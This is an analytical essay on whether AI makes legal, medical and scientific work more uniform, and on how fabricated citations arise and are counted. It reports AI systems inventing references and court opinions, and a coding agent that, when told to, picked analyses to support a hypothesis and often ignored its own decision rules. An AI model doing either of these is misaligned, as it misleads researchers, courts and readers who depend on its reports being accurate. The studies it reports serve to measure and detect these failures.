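Supporters of AI drafting compare it with the courts' current performance. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026) argues that overworked courts are the real concern. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests a trial in which both parties could agree to an AI judge and keep the right to appeal to a human one.

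Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts the opposite of homogenisation. He expects AI to make opinions easier to produce and more widely available, and judicial writing "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative". This could happen if judges used the time they saved to write concurrences, or to give reasons in cases they would otherwise decide without any. Even conventional reasons give later courts more to work with than none. But livelier prose would not help those courts if the arguments were the same.

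### The missing evidence from judgments

No known study measures whether AI use has made actual judgments less varied, and Slaw cites none. The claim that it has, or will, is inferred from other kinds of writing and from tests of models.

Steph Swierenga, a reader who commented on the column, proposes measuring whether judges cite a shrinking set of authorities and whether decisions in comparable cases are becoming more similar in wording and structure, using the years before AI drafting as a baseline. Both measurements are feasible, but a new leading case could concentrate citations even without AI, and longer judgments could raise similarity scores. Neither measurement would reliably detect the loss of the second route in the subletting cases. To detect that loss, someone would have to read comparable judgments and record the reasons each one depends on.

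## Medical decisions and scientific research

Medicine offers direct evidence on whether AI makes professionals agree more, because several doctors can read the same biopsy slide with and without AI, and experts can then establish what it shows. In law, by contrast, two judges seldom decide the same case separately. More agreement on a diagnosis is a gain if doctors agree on the right one. But medicine also involves choices that no test can settle, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. When several treatments are reasonable, the best choice depends partly on what the patient values, so uniform advice may suit some patients badly.

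### Agreement on a diagnosis

According to Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026), doctors have differed widely for over fifty years in how they treat the same illness. Much of this variation is noise, and efforts to standardise care have not eliminated it.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested whether AI makes pathologists more consistent. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals graded 115 slides of throat tissue on a four-step scale from normal to invasive cancer. They did this once with an AI's grade on screen and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

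κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.6 if two pathologists agree on 80% of slides and would agree on 50% by chance. The study used a version that gives partial credit when two grades are close. The average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 without AI to 0.736 with it, and the share of cancers they detected rose from 82.7% to 88.8%.

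Doctors who become more accurate will agree more, even if their errors remain independent. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and two doctors each independently choose the right one with probability a. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If a rises from 0.8 to 0.9, agreement rises from 68% to 82%. Researchers therefore have to look at the cases that doctors got wrong to find out whether AI causes shared errors.

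In the throat study, pathologists using AI missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancer slides, compared with about 54 without AI. But 19 of the 35 misses were on six slides that the AI had also misread. In five of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without AI. The AI had marked its answers on all six slides as low-confidence, but less experienced pathologists still followed some of its worst errors. Pathologists found the cancer in the other 29 readings of the six slides, so they did not simply copy the AI. AI therefore reduced the total number of missed cancers but concentrated many of the remaining misses on the same patients.

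Most of the other studies that measured agreement also found an increase. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease, and *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* tested radiologists and emergency doctors. *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* covers two markers in tumour tissue, Ki67 and HER2. Only *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* did not find an increase. The studies calculated agreement in different ways, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

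| Task | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grading throat biopsies | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Finding fractures in brittle bones | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Finding hip fractures in children | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Scoring Ki67 in breast cancer | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scoring HER2 in breast cancer | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Scoring prostate MRI scans | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The prostate result arose because each radiologist gave almost the same scores with AI as without it, so the AI had little chance to bring their scores closer together. The breast cancer pathologists agreed perfectly once they had AI, with a kappa of 1.00. This is not evidence of accuracy, because they would also have agreed perfectly if the AI had been wrong and they had all copied it.

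The fracture studies provide some of that missing evidence. In 86 instances on the brittle-bone X-rays, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. They had become more consistent without giving up their own judgement. In the hip study, AI also made the three less experienced doctors better at telling fractured hips from healthy ones.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed diseases of varying rarity. In one rarity group, their accuracy varied widely without AI but ranged only from 46.7% to 50% with it. Similar accuracy does not necessarily mean agreement, because doctors who each diagnose half the cases correctly may be right about different cases.

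The timing of AI help may affect whether doctors share errors. In their experiment on cancer diagnosis, He and colleagues compared the accuracy of each group's combined judgement with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. Without AI, the combined judgement was right 82.1% of the time, 5.3 percentage points below that benchmark. Trainees who had AI help on the first 15 of 30 cases reached 93.2%, 2.6 points below their benchmark. A group that instead had limited AI help during training reached 86.1%, 5.8 points below its benchmark. Both kinds of help made individuals more accurate, but only help during the task clearly reduced the accuracy lost to shared errors.

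Some medical educators want homogenisation and call it that. In *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training*, Wu and Li (2026) followed 100 junior eye doctors in China who were learning to manage diabetic eye damage. Half practised for 12 weeks on a simulator that compared their decisions with national guidelines and the consensus of senior specialists. Afterwards, their treatment decisions matched expert consensus with a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for doctors who had conventional training.

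The two groups looked similar in background but came from different training tracks, so they may have differed in other ways. The simulator had drilled its users to match an expert consensus, so their high score on a test of such agreement is unsurprising. The doctors who used it also scored higher for adapting treatment to the individual patient (90 out of 100, compared with 65), so doctors can follow the same method and still treat different patients differently.

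### Fewer errors and misplaced trust

The best evidence of benefits in ordinary care comes from Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check what a clinician enters in a patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional comment and red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

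Whether patients recovered better is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Employees of OpenAI, which makes the model, and of the company that runs the clinics helped write the study. ReachMD reports a later randomised trial of AI support in 16 Kenyan clinics, with more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians again made better decisions, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it.

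AI Consult comments on a decision that the clinician has already begun to record, whereas many chatbots supply the first suggestion. This could preserve more variety, because a clinician whose plan gets a green light has no reason to change it. But clinicians did learn to meet the tool's standards, and the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. This convergence is welcome if the warnings are right, but it does not show whether clinicians also began to choose the same treatment where several were acceptable.

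A convincing source can make a wrong answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

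The researchers asked the physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When a physician was initially wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where they considered at least one source supportive, and in 34% of cases where they considered none supportive. When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases with a source they considered supportive, and in 23 of 25 cases without one.

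These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, if a hospital gives every doctor the same tool, a misleading answer with a plausible source could persuade many of them. The study's data could help test this, since three physicians answered many of the same questions. If AI causes shared errors, physicians who abandon a right answer should tend to do so on the same questions.

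### Choices that depend on the patient's values

Some medical decisions have no right answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 cases in which a doctor must recommend one of two medically reasonable options. Each option favours some values over others: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing the patient good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. In one case, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which may keep them safe, or respect their wish to leave.

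Twenty-five US physicians each chose an option in every case, and 12 language models answered every case ten times. The researchers measured disagreement by base-2 entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so in a typical case each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times.

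The physicians' entropy measures disagreement among 25 people, while each model's entropy measures how often one system changes its answer. A physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent as the models. The comparison still shows that one model cannot stand in for a panel of physicians, because asking it repeatedly does not produce the range of their views. The models were not noticeably less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

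A fairer test compares models with one another. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each physician and each model gave to the four values, based on their choices. On a scale where 0 means identical priorities, two models differed by 0.100 on average and two physicians by 0.114, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to establish that models vary as much as physicians, but it shows no sign that models from different companies share one set of medical values.

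GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. If a hospital adopted one of these models and its doctors followed the advice, patients' wishes would count for less across the hospital. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture", because the hospital's patients are exposed only to the model it chose and don't benefit from the variety among other models.

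The models' explanations were more balanced than their recommendations. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values on each side before the recommendation. A doctor who reads the whole answer, rather than only the last line, may find a good reason to reject its conclusion.

Other researchers found models much less consistent. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four hospital decisions without a clear right answer. Some models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time when they received the same case five times, and different models agreed about as often as chance would predict. This study covered only four decisions, and Chandak and colleagues' cases stated the patient's wishes, which may have made them easier to answer consistently. But the conflicting results are a reason not to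 treat consistency as a fixed property of medical AI.

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, examined the choice of what to discuss with patients when there is no time to discuss everything. They used a 2017 survey in which 137 physicians rated how likely they were to raise services such as cancer screening or advice on diet with two hypothetical patients. Seven language models each took the same survey 137 times, playing physicians of different ages, sexes and levels of experience.

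The models ranked preventive services much as the physicians did, but their ratings varied less. When a visit left five minutes for prevention, the typical spread of ratings on a five-point scale was about 1.4 points for the physicians and about 0.5 for the models. The models nearly always matched the physicians on services that most physicians would raise or most would skip. Where physicians were divided, the models' ratings tended to fall on one side. For example, 38% of physicians gave high priority to advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits, compared with 8.8% of simulated physicians.

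Making lifestyle advice rarer would be a loss even by the survey's own standard of life-years gained, because physicians already give it less priority than its benefits justify. In three of the four scenarios, however, four of the seven models chose services with a higher average benefit than the physicians did, partly because they chose fewer. A model can therefore raise the average benefit of the chosen services while making lifestyle advice rare. The variation among the simulated physicians is also weak evidence of how much real users' choices would vary, since a model has the same knowledge whether it plays a 27-year-old man or a 60-year-old woman.

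### Why consistent models may not produce uniform doctors

Doctors will converge on a model's recommendation only if they consult the same model, describe the patient similarly and follow the advice. Chandak and colleagues gave every model the same written case. In practice, doctors gather the facts themselves, and one may mention a patient's fear of hospitals that another never asked about. Reversing the values in a case changed the models' recommendations 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% for rewording alone. Differences in what doctors report could therefore lead the same model to advise them differently.

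How often doctors follow AI advice seems to depend on the setting. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and then changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a program could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the program might have missed a modest loss of variety.

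Even if doctors follow the advice, the profession may not become more uniform at first, because a model's default can add support to a minority view, as in the lease example. A randomised experiment could settle this by comparing how much doctors' recommendations vary on cases like these with and without an assistant. Chandak and colleagues tested models and physicians separately, so their results don't show how using an assistant affects that variation.

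### Whether AI agents choose the same research methods

Scientists also make choices that have no single right answer, such as which countries to include in a comparison. In one project, 73 research teams used the same data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) later gave this task to two coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each completed it 20 times without human help or memory of earlier runs.

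The researchers compared these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. They checked each analysis for 174 possible choices, such as which statistical method it used and which countries it covered. To measure the similarity of two analyses, they divided the number of choices the analyses shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
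|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses across 20 teams or runs | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Used the 13 countries of an earlier study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

By the similarity measure, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human teams', and Codex's were clearly more alike than the humans'. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of method and Claude Code exceeded it, but that is true only of the number of analyses. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries, which had been an important source of disagreement among the human teams.

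The agents were more thorough in other respects. All of their plans proposed checking the result against a different source of immigration data, which none of the human plans mentioned. The agents' conclusions were similar to the humans'. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3, while 8 of 72 human teams did.

The researchers then tried to bias the agents, first by telling them to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved, and the small rise in favourable verdicts could have been due to chance.

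A more direct instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code. The researchers asked both agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

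Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. In 12 of its 20 plans under the new prompt, Claude Code did not specify in advance what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs ended in a favourable verdict. But 18 of the 20 runs ended that way, including at least six of the eight with a rule, so having a rule in the plan was evidently not enough to prevent a favourable verdict. Claude Code quoted a rule set in advance in only two of its 20 conclusions, compared with ten under the original prompt, so it may often have written a rule and then not applied it.

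The reversal is a shared slant that came from the prompt. It left the verdicts as varied as before, because a split of 18 to 2 is as varied as a split of 2 to 18. Researchers who wanted different answers could use the same agent to reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same estimates. Looking only at how varied the methods were would not reveal this.

The experiment also covers just one task, in which the agents received the question, the hypothesis and the main data. They could choose their method but not their subject. A field could keep a healthy range of methods while its members all studied the same few questions.

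### What scientists choose to study

*AI expands scientists' impact but contracts science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2024), cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, provides some evidence that AI use narrows research. It found that individual scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, but that AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics across science. This is compatible with the results from the coding agents, because a hundred scientists could analyse one popular dataset in a hundred ways while subjects without good data went unstudied.

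Scientists who adopt AI early may already be more productive or work in fashionable fields, so AI alone is unlikely to explain their large individual gains. The range of research topics could also be narrowing because many AI methods need plentiful data, which would lead the scientists who use them to converge on topics where such data exists. This could happen even if their AI tools never suggested a topic.

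AI use can also increase the variety of research. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude from a review of several fields that AI can help people work across disciplines, although they also find the familiar loss of collective variety. For example, a biologist who uses an AI assistant to learn enough statistics for a new kind of study may take up a question that nobody in either field would have asked.

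### Peer review

Scientists also review each other's papers before journals and conferences accept them. Editors ask for several reviews partly to get independent opinions. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, forbade reviewers to generate their reviews with AI. According to Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, 21% of the conference's roughly 75,000 reviews were AI-generated anyway.

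Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 AI-generated peer reviews with human reviews of the same papers, so differences in the papers' quality cannot explain the results. The AI-generated reviews gave higher scores, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The study's abstract gives it as a full point and the main text as 10%, but the averages in the text, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.30 points, or about 7%. The cause is also uncertain, because reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may already be more lenient or less interested in the paper.

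Human and AI-generated reviews also emphasised different criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to discuss whether the method would work at a larger scale. An AI model sorted the comments into these categories, so some of the differences may reflect how it classifies each style of prose.

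A single AI-generated review can add variety by applying different criteria, for example by raising reproducibility when three human reviews do not. Variety is at risk when several reviewers of the same paper use AI. If each paper gets four reviews and 21% of all reviews are AI-generated at random, about one paper in five will have at least two AI-generated reviews. An editor could mistake these for independent opinions, although both may emphasise the same criteria because they came from the same model.

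## Fabricated citations: how they arise, are counted and are caught

Peer reviewers seldom have time to look up every work in a paper's reference list, and some of the listed works do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 conference paper. The reference is to an article about AI in language learning, and it lists three authors, the year 2022, a real journal and pages 1–15. The article does not exist, and the link in the reference leads to a paper on a different subject.

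### How a model composes a reference

A language model that answers without searching the web writes a reference as it writes anything else, by predicting the next piece of text rather than looking the reference up. References follow a strict pattern, so the model can supply a surname common in the field, a likely year, a title made of the field's usual terms and a journal that publishes such work. The training text repeats the details of a famous paper many times, so the most likely combination is usually the true one. With an obscure paper, the model may combine plausible details into a false reference.

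Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without search access for references in four fields. When Naser asked questions on the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, as expected if models struggle with papers that their training text rarely mentions. Naser also cites Linardon and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

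The share of references that failed Naser's check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better, since the older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate, 48.8%. These rates are probably somewhat too high. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. A reference to a real paper would therefore fail if it gave the wrong authors and year. Another model searched the web for 75 of the references classed as fabricated and found that eight were real. Several of the ten models were small, inexpensive versions, and today's leading models may do much better.

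### What search access leaves unsolved

A model with search access can copy a reference from a page it has found instead of composing one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten such systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

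Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a higher rate of invented addresses than ordinary models with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). Most of the difference came from Google's agent, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so more searching does not necessarily lead to more invented addresses. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

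Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool to test links before finishing an answer. The share of confirmed broken links fell from 5–16%, depending on the model, to less than 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors, but most of these links worked in an ordinary browser.

A link can work even when the page does not support the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with access to real cases still made errors 17–33% of the time.

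### Invented works, wrong details and unsupported claims

Suppose a lawyer cites a case to show that a tenant may sublet. The case may not exist. It may exist under a different name or date, so a patient reader could still find it. Or every detail of the citation may be correct, but the judgment is about repairs and never mentions subletting.

According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a database lookup can show that a case does not exist or that its name does not match its citation. A checker needs the text of the judgment to find a misquotation, a wrong page number or a misrepresented ruling.

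In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) believe that citations of real works that don't support the claim are more common than invented citations, and harder to detect. Their audit counts only titles that do not exist, so a paper could pass it and still misdescribe many of the works it cites.

It can also be hard to distinguish an invented work from a real one cited with wrong details. If a reference resembles a real paper but has the wrong title and authors, a model may have made it up, or someone may have copied it carelessly. Sakai and colleagues count such a reference as fabricated if at least two important details match no reliable source.

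### Checking a reference list

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six computational-linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the references. One program reads the reference list from the PDF, and another splits each entry into authors, title, year and other details. This produced 741,656 references.
2. Look them up in several databases, because no single database covers everything. To keep the task manageable, the researchers looked up only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's main conferences.
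3. Compare the details and flag any reference without a close match.
4. Check the flagged references by hand, using any link or identifier and then a web search.

To compare titles, they used the formula:

similarity = 1 − d/L

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. They flagged a reference if every title in the databases scored below 0.9. "The law of subletting" and "The law of subleasing" differ by two characters out of 21, so they score 0.905 and count as a match. This tolerance allows a real title with a scanning error to pass, but it also allows an invented title that is very close to a real one.

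Other checks begin with an identifier such as the DOI, a permanent code for a publication. If the DOI leads to a different paper from the one cited, the reference is faulty, but the author may only have mistyped the code, so the checker still has to search for the title.

The program flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the hand check found a fabricated one in 295 of them. Most of the false alarms came from scanning errors and imperfect matching. Of the papers with at least four flagged references, 77% contained a fabricated one. But two-thirds of the papers with a fabricated reference had only one or two flagged references, so an editor who examined only the papers with the most flags would miss most of them.

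Several free tools automate the first three steps. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong details and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
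|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker caught almost every fabricated reference but also flagged half of the sound ones. Fabricated references are much rarer in ordinary papers than in this test, so nearly all of its warnings there would be false. If four references in 1,000 were fabricated, a tool with the same error rates would probably flag all four, along with about 500 sound ones. The test's error rates may not be typical, because it used only three documents and one badly extracted reference list can cause many false alarms at once. Badalova and Mayr recommend using the tools for a first screening and checking every warning by hand.

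Comparing several models' answers can also help catch fabricated citations. Naser found that 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real. However, relying on this filter would tend to concentrate citations on a few well-known sources.

### Why counts in science differ

Topaz and colleagues (2026) audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet*. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, they checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, a similar code from a medical database. They counted a reference as fabricated if its code led to a different work and its title did not appear in the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

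Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without deciding which individual references were fabricated. Even before ChatGPT, some titles matched nothing in the databases, because of formatting errors or because the databases lacked the work. The researchers treated that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later rise to AI:

estimated fabricated references = (share unmatched now − share unmatched before) × number of references

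If 1% of titles were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, the estimate is four fabricated references in every 1,000. By August 2025, the unmatched share had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv (a similar site for biology), 0.27 in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical articles) and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The researchers assumed that the trend would continue to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

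Topaz and colleagues also used articles from PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references there for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

Much of the gap probably comes from references without an identifying code such as a DOI, which Topaz and colleagues did not check. A model can invent a title without inventing a DOI, so their count is best treated as a minimum. The larger estimate includes references without codes, but it depends on the baseline. If authors began to cite more real works that the databases lack, the method would count those extra works as fabricated too. The method can also undercount, because the researchers accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even if those papers had all copied an invented reference.

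Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.6% of papers. The 2025 rate is far above the biomedical rate. Researchers who work on language models may use them more, and Zhao and colleagues also found high rates in computer science. The difference in method also matters, because Sakai and colleagues' definition can include real papers with several wrong details. Their count is still a minimum, since they did not look up most references to journals outside the field. They also stopped checking a paper once they found one fabricated reference, so they do not have a total for fabricated references.

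None of these audits shows that AI produced every fabricated reference. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) as other possible causes. Authors can also copy a fabricated reference from another paper or a reference manager without using AI. Still, there is good evidence that AI caused much of the rise in fabricated references. The rise followed the spread of language models, and fabricated references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

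Existing review catches few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also followed bioRxiv papers containing references that matched no database record, and found that 85.3% of those references remained when the papers appeared in journals. Some may have been real works missing from the databases, which the authors had no reason to remove. As more papers cite works that don't exist, Google Scholar lists more of those works, so a quick search becomes a less reliable check.

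### Fabricated cases in court

The first prominent court case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim filed in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for defending the false citations as well as for the original mistake.

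Charlotin's public database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a total of 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill, a legal data company, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

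A separate British collection reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. He warns that the collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

In *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, published on 2 November, Rose (2026) describes a case that shows why that warning matters. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child. Its written record of the decision cited *R v J*, a supposed 2024 case that does not exist, three times. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied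 that the legal principles in the record were not in that case either.

The prosecutor said the citation was to a real work but had wrong details. The other side said the work also did not support the claim. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the false citation did not affect the outcome, because the issue was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. They did not say how the citation had arisen, so AI may not have been involved. In July the CPS had admitted that AI produced false citations in an earlier extradition case, and LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports two invented cases there.

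### Why detected cases do not give a rate

The number of decisions in a database such as Charlotin's depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = filings × share with a fabricated citation × share of those that a court notices and the database records

If lawyers submit 10,000 filings in a year, 2% contain a fabricated citation, and half of those end up in a database of such cases, the database gains 100 cases. If they submit 30,000 filings the next year, only 1% contain a fabricated citation, but 80% of those reach the database, it gains 240. The yearly count more than doubles even though the share of filings with a fabricated citation halves.

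Courts and lawyers have more reason to look for false citations than they did in 2023. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers have learned to ask for compensation for the time they spend dealing with false citations. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that discovered the false citations in their filing. Judges have also become more alert, and people are likely to report more cases to a well-known database.

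People without separate legal representation are involved in 64% of the British entries, but this does not show that they cite fabricated authorities more often than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many filings from each group used AI. Judges may also be more likely to check an authority that a non-lawyer cites.

The scientific audits are better evidence of a trend because the researchers knew how many papers they had searched and applied the same procedure to every year. Closer scrutiny therefore cannot explain the tenfold rise that Topaz and colleagues found. A comparable figure for courts would require checking a random sample of filings, including those nobody had challenged.

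## How the two harms differ, and how an institution can test for each

A fabricated citation and a loss of variety can come from the same request. A lawyer who asks an AI assistant for authorities on subletting may get one case that does not exist and three real ones that it also gives everyone else who asks. The opposing lawyer can expose the false case by looking it up, but nothing in the filing shows that other users get the same three real cases.

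| | Fabricated citation | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm lies | In one document | In a collection of documents or decisions |
| What to check against | Law reports, catalogues and databases | What the same people would have produced without AI |
| Who can notice | Anyone who looks up the reference | Someone who compares many documents |
| Who is responsible | Whoever signed the document | No single author, though the institution that chose the tool can act |
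| How to correct it | Remove the citation and any argument that depends on it | Change when or how people use the tool |

Responsibility may be the most important practical difference. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers keep checking AI-written briefs because the penalties for a false citation cost more than the checking. A similar penalty for homogenisation is hard to imagine, because a lawyer who uses the same argument as everyone else has broken no rule and may have served the client well.

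### Sound documents in a narrowing collection

Suppose a hundred lawyers write letters about the same lease, and every letter cites real cases that support its advice. If 99 of the letters became copies of the first, only one argument would remain, but all hundred letters would still pass even a perfect accuracy check, because the checker looks at one letter at a time.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version of this with 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, changed the years and hid the citation counts, so that the models could not pick papers by prestige. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote 120 short pieces each. For each piece, the model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers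 discarded the few fabricated references.

Each model's 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of its citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if it had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers, and tended to favour core methods over applications. Spreading the work evenly over all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists.

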